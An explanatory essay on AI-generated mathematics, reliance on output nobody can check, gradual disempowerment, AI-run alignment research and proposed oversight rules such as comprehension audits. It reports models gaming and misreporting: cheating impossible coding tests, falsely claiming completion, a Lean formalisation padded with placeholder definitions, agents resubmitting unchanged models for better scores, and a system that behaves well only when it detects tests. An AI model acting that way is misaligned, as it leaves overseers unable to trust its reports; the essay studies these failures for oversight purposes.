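Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Here, the hints would include looking for a counterexample and trying number systems of increasing size. He guesses that the full set would be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in the literature. A short set would also make the result unusually easy to explain. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of the proof that takes only 14,831 lines of Lean, though it assumes two earlier theorems without proof. Even the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about five times as long.

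Other mathematicians soon built on the result. The simplified proof guaranteed an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin raised this to 1.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion that began on 21 May and further work from June. Renewed interest in the subject led Senger to publish *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), an unfinished attempt at a related question that dates mostly from 2015 to 2021.

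### From solving to digesting

Terence Tao has argued that mathematicians should now give more credit for "digesting" proofs, which means absorbing them, simplifying them and relating them to other mathematics. A mathematician with 45 years' experience writes in Nautilus that many colleagues want to change doctoral training so that students not only solve a problem but also digest the solution and explain it to mathematicians and to scientists in other fields. Undergraduate courses might use more oral exams and presentations, because AI can easily do standard homework.

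A mathematician can use a theorem by relying on its statement, so the essay's claim that people can't apply mathematics without knowing why it works is too strong. Its example supports the narrower claim that finding a new application can require people to combine several areas of mathematics and ask a question nobody has set them. Researchers did both in the 2000s when they made MRI scans much faster by showing that a machine could reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than anyone had thought necessary.

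Tao went further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026. The Indian Express reports that he said more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" would actively harm the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can produce ideas worth more than the final answer, and a machine that solves the problem too soon may stop people from finding those ideas.

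The history of Erdős's problems partly supports him. Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved a related problem about the smallest possible number of different distances between *n* points. Gowers says their work brought unexpected tools into the field, which led to solutions of many other problems. A machine that had given only the answer would not have provided those tools.

But long effort can also be misdirected. Bloom thinks people spent most of their time on the unit-distance conjecture trying to prove it, although it was false. The machine's answer ended that effort and gave mathematicians new questions within days. Tao's argument is weaker when an answer shows that earlier work was misdirected, and strongest when AI supplies answers without useful ideas or when people lose interest in a problem once it is solved.

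### Whether digestion can keep up

Nine mathematicians helped explain the unit-distance proof, which was a single result. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three a day later because a sign error in one had undermined the other two. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of results. If a specialist needed a month to digest each family, the release would take 31 person-years. Mathematicians could manage that once, but a similar release every month would keep 372 specialists busy full time.

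Few mathematicians may want to do that work on a company's terms. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that it was wrong to release a "deluge of unverified proofs" and leave researchers to check them without pay. OpenAI says 300 of the remaining 719 main results have Lean proofs. Formalising the rest would reduce the checking, but somebody would still have to explain them. Mathematicians could also put off working through many of the results until someone needed them.

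AI could do much of the explaining too, as it has for the Riemann proof. After Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, Tao worked through the counterexample in a long exchange with GPT-5.6, as Alberto describes. The Nautilus essay calls AI's mathematical writing "quite primitive" and says, without giving figures, that people can't understand most of OpenAI's manuscripts. But it also notes that ChatGPT couldn't do basic arithmetic four years ago, so AI's poor writing today is weak evidence that people will remain better at explaining.

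Clear explanations can give readers a false sense of understanding, so researchers could compare human and AI explanations of the same proof by testing readers on new problems afterwards, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. If AI's explanations proved better, mathematicians would have less reason to write their own, but they would still need time to learn from AI's. The grandmasters, four of the world's best chess players, still missed 27 of the 51 new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, which came without explanations.

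## Dangers of relying on output nobody can check, and proposed rules

Little is at stake when a grandmaster can't see why AlphaZero's move is best, but a hospital or government that acts on an answer nobody can check could do serious harm. The answer could contain an error that spreads into later work, or serve an aim other than the one people asked for. Even if the answers were good, people could become unable to repair the systems that supply them, and the owners of those systems could gain power over everyone else.

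### How an error spreads

An unnoticed error does more damage when other people build on it. If 100 studies each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, on average one will be wrong. If all 100 instead rely on a single earlier result that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by October's sign error, but errors in AI development could be harder to undo. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in AI-written research code can affect the model the code helps train, and that removing the flaw may mean retraining the model.

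A computer check can also hide a gap. Park describes an attempt to have an AI system formalise the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the number theory the proof needed, so the system used placeholder definitions instead. The code compiled, but the resulting proof established nothing, and anyone who knew only that it had compiled could have built on it.

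The best reply is that science has always contained errors, and later work usually exposes them. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, accept that this kind of correction works well in physics, where ideas are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are not. It also works only if the error is found before someone acts on it and does permanent damage.

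### Output that serves another aim

An AI system can pursue the wrong aim without anyone intending it. Training can favour answers that only look right, as it did with the programming model rewarded for passing two simple tests. People may then act on those answers.

Newer models also cheat, according to developers' own reports cited by Bowkis and colleagues. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because models are more likely to cheat when a task is impossible, and the developers did catch the cheating. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to become harder to catch as AI takes on work that is harder to verify.

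People can often protect themselves by testing what an AI system produces, even if they don't know the system's aims. A trial can show whether a drug helps patients, whatever the aims of the system that designed it. But a test protects people only from the problems it can detect. An AI system's economic plan could raise growth as promised while also favouring the system's developer in ways nobody thought to measure.

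### Dependence and power

People can become dependent on an AI system even when its output is accurate. Specialists stop practising or retire, employers don't replace them, and when the system fails, nobody can repair it or do its work. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that more accurate AI doesn't remove this danger. Rare failures give people little practice, as Bainbridge warned, and also make them slower to notice they have lost the skill.

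Park compares mathematicians to the engineers who understand water chemistry in an automated treatment plant, who are needed when the plant fails in a way its designers didn't foresee. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Park attributes the decline to budget cuts and restructuring as well as to the belief that machines can do mathematics, so these figures don't show how much AI contributed.

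Nobody can repair everything they depend on, so a society needs enough specialists, spare systems and competing suppliers. A hospital with two AI suppliers can switch if one withdraws its product. But switching won't help if both systems fail on the same patients, and once the last specialists are gone, replacing them could take a decade or more.

Dependence also gives power to the systems' owners, because people who can't assess an answer have to trust whoever controls the system that gave it. Outsiders are already in this position with OpenAI's withheld Yang–Mills proof. This dependence would matter far more for advice on taxes or war, because the owner could choose which answers to release and nobody else could tell whether they were sound.

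In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader loss, "gradual disempowerment", in which even the owners could eventually lose influence. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, that need shrinks, and votes and consumer choices have less effect. Culture could change in the same way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that societies have so far needed cultures that keep people alive and productive, but would no longer need them if AI did the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that none of this requires a hostile AI system or a sudden advance.

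One reply is that people could live on shares in AI companies, or on benefits funded by taxing those companies. Kulveit argues in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that such replies move the problem from one part of society to another. Citizens can rely on the state to tax AI companies only if they still have influence over it, and that influence weakens too as the state needs them less.

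Another objection is that several gradual scenarios, according to *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), assume AI progress would continue without interruption while people lost their influence. Strikes, elections or new laws could interrupt the process long before it was complete. The argument for gradual disempowerment describes a possible mechanism but gives little reason to assign it a particular probability. The employment data described earlier show no widespread displacement of workers so far.

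### AI safety research done by AI

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people give them. Some developers plan to have AI do more and more of this research, with each generation of models helping to make the next one safe. If an error in the research went undetected, a company could release a dangerous system believing it was safe, and then use that system to evaluate its successor.

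Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research weren't secretly working against their developers. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how well the results predict the system's behaviour in use. Experts may disagree about that judgement, and no program can score it.

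Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would clear the system if it were false. Then the chance that all ten clear it is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

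AI systems that do research may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which lets the model being tested see what the test is looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested the more measurable part of this work. They had AI agents try to fix ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in a small, openly available model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on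 three to five tests, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test for each fault completely hidden.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on the hidden test. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal, as the paper acknowledges, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing scores, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

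The team then tried something closer to the plan of using one model to make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been trying to raise the early version's score on that audit, so the result may overstate how much its behaviour improved elsewhere.

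People did much of their checking before the agents started. They read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each proposed test to make sure it measured the intended fault. The agents then produced 1,601 methods, far too many for people to check by rerunning them. Each agent had to explain its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so a person could follow it later. One AI monitor looked for forbidden shortcuts in the code, and another compared the code with the paper.

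After the runs, AI reviewers searched the agents' records and found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. The reviewers found no cheating in any method that the paper reports as a success. But Opus 4.8 did both the research and much of the monitoring, so the monitors may have missed cheating that an independent checker would have caught.

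The check for side effects was coarse because it would reject a method only if the models' score for following instructions fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The score fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The study is good evidence that AI can fix a fault once people have built a sound test for it. It doesn't cover faults that nobody has thought to test for, or how to judge whether good test results make a system safe to release. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

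### When people can rely on what they don't understand

Passengers can safely board aircraft without knowing how the wings work because aircraft have long track records and backup systems, and are tested for years before they carry the public. The same safeguards could let people use AI output that they don't understand.

A system's track record can be evidence that it is reliable even if nobody can explain how it works. A system that failed once in every 1,000 uses on average would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 uses without a failure, so a clean record over 3,000 uses is good evidence that a system fails less often than that. A backup built on a different principle can take over when the main system fails. Introducing a system in stages limits the damage while its record is still short. A hospital, for example, could try it on 50 closely watched patients before using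 it on 500.

These methods work less well as failures become rarer and more serious. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million uses without a failure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a massive increase in the evidence needed to move from everyday reliability to the level of aviation. An AI company that replaces its model every few months may never collect that much evidence about any one version.

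A track record also covers only the conditions a system has already faced. A system that behaved well whenever it detected a test could have a perfect record and still be dangerous. Backups fail together if they share a flaw, and introducing a system in stages helps only if harm appears early and on a small scale. All three safeguards could be inadequate for alignment research on very capable systems, because the first serious failure might be too large to recover from.

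### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose making AI companies show that their staff understand the research they approve. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or an experiment, and question the people who directed it and accepted its results. These people would be responsible for all of the work, even if hundreds of AI agents had done it.

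The meeting would resemble a doctoral oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the reasons for their decisions, and to know the results well. They would not have to explain how the AI model works internally, because nobody in the industry can. No one person would have to know everything, but someone would have to be able to answer each important question.

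| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team understands every important part | Work continues |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part | A manager must fix it by a deadline |
| Failure | Nobody understands something important, or there are many gaps | The company pauses any release that depends on the work until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem |

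If the meeting did not happen by its deadline, the unit would be treated as having failed until it did. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's right to release anything, withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Staff could appeal, and the company could not discipline individuals for gaps in their understanding.

Auditors don't have to examine everything to detect a widespread problem. Let *f* be the share of work that would fail an audit. If auditors choose at random from a large amount of work, each audit has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding no failure. The probability that *n* audits all find none is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one failure, the auditors need:

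1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ = *p*

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If a quarter of the work would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding a failure, the number of audits they need is *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = −4.605 / −0.2877, or about 16.01, which rounds up to 17. They would need 44 if a tenth of the work would fail, and 90 if a twentieth would.

The formula assumes that auditors always recognise a failure. If they missed one in five, *f* would in effect fall from 25% to 20%, and they would need 21 audits. Because random checks tend to miss rare problems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest auditing some work chosen at random and some chosen because it is important or shows signs of hurried review.

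### Other proposed rules

Comprehension audits build on Lin and colleagues' idea of a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum a person must understand about a task to oversee AI doing it. The person must be able to test an answer rather than accept it because it sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop or ask for help. A doctor, for example, would have to be able to spot a contradiction in a patient's records, but wouldn't have to make every diagnosis unaided.

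Employers would test this regularly without AI, for example by planting errors in medical charts or bugs in software. If a worker fell below the threshold, the employer would have to redesign the work, narrow the worker's role or give the responsibility to someone else. Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses below the threshold instead of declining steadily. They don't set a numerical level, so each profession would have to find its own threshold, if a sharp one exists.

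Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains a related requirement. Developers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons", as quoted in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists abilities that overseers must have, including interpreting the output correctly, staying aware of automation bias and overriding the system.

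How much this achieves will depend on how regulators test compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two approaches. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. A practical test would measure whether people caught the system's errors while overseeing it for a set time. Experiments on automation bias suggest that a person could satisfy the checklist and still miss the errors. Article 14 is also about overseeing a system in use, so it doesn't require AI researchers to understand the code that built the system.

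Mathematicians have also proposed rules. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), according to Universiteit Leiden (2026), and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their published work, even when AI helped produce it. It suggests that professional bodies might require a human description of the central arguments in a machine-made proof, and a formal proof where appropriate.

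The declaration appeared in June, more than five months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came with the formal check but without a full human description. A journal that followed the suggestion could wait for a fuller explanation before publishing, while mathematicians kept using the verified theorem. But the declaration is voluntary, and a company can announce a result without a journal.

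### Whether the rules would work

Staff could rehearse for a comprehension audit by memorising an AI system's explanations. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving them little notice, asking unexpected follow-up questions and checking for records that they understood the work when they approved it. Auditors could also change one detail and ask what would happen, as in the example of Pepys's loaded dice. Staff who studied hard enough to answer would at least understand the work under audit, but auditors might wrongly assume that they understood the rest of their work too.

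The meetings would take little time. If four people attended each of 17 meetings for 90 minutes, they would spend 102 hours in total. Preparing for the meetings would take more effort, because the auditors would need expert knowledge and months of access to the company. Understanding the work would probably take the most effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's actions has to keep track of its goals, its plan and what it has already done, which current software does little to support. A company that took the rule seriously might have to slow its AI agents to a pace its staff could follow.

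A company that paused a release after a failed audit could lose customers to a competitor that had never held one. A legal requirement for every leading developer would reduce this pressure within one country, but foreign competitors could still gain an advantage. Auditors who depended on the company for income or access might also hesitate to fail it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise includes testing what staff understand. They also acknowledge that nobody has tried these audits in practice, and they propose a trial without binding penalties.

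The rules are weakest when no auditor can follow the output either. If an AI system invented a safety method based on concepts no person had, the staff would fail the audit, and nobody could tell them what a good answer would have been. The audit would show that people didn't understand the method, but not whether the method worked.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could review. Another AI system would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, to test how much information they preserved. This could help if there was too much to read, but not if the new studies were still too hard to understand. Park would require AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check, but concedes that a valid proof can start from false premises.

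Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a system list what they don't understand about it and say whether it matters. The researchers have designed tests of this kind of understanding but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. Not knowing how a drug works might be acceptable if doctors use it only as it was tested in trials. But if the approver didn't understand the main reason for believing that a powerful AI system was safe, that would be grounds for not releasing it.
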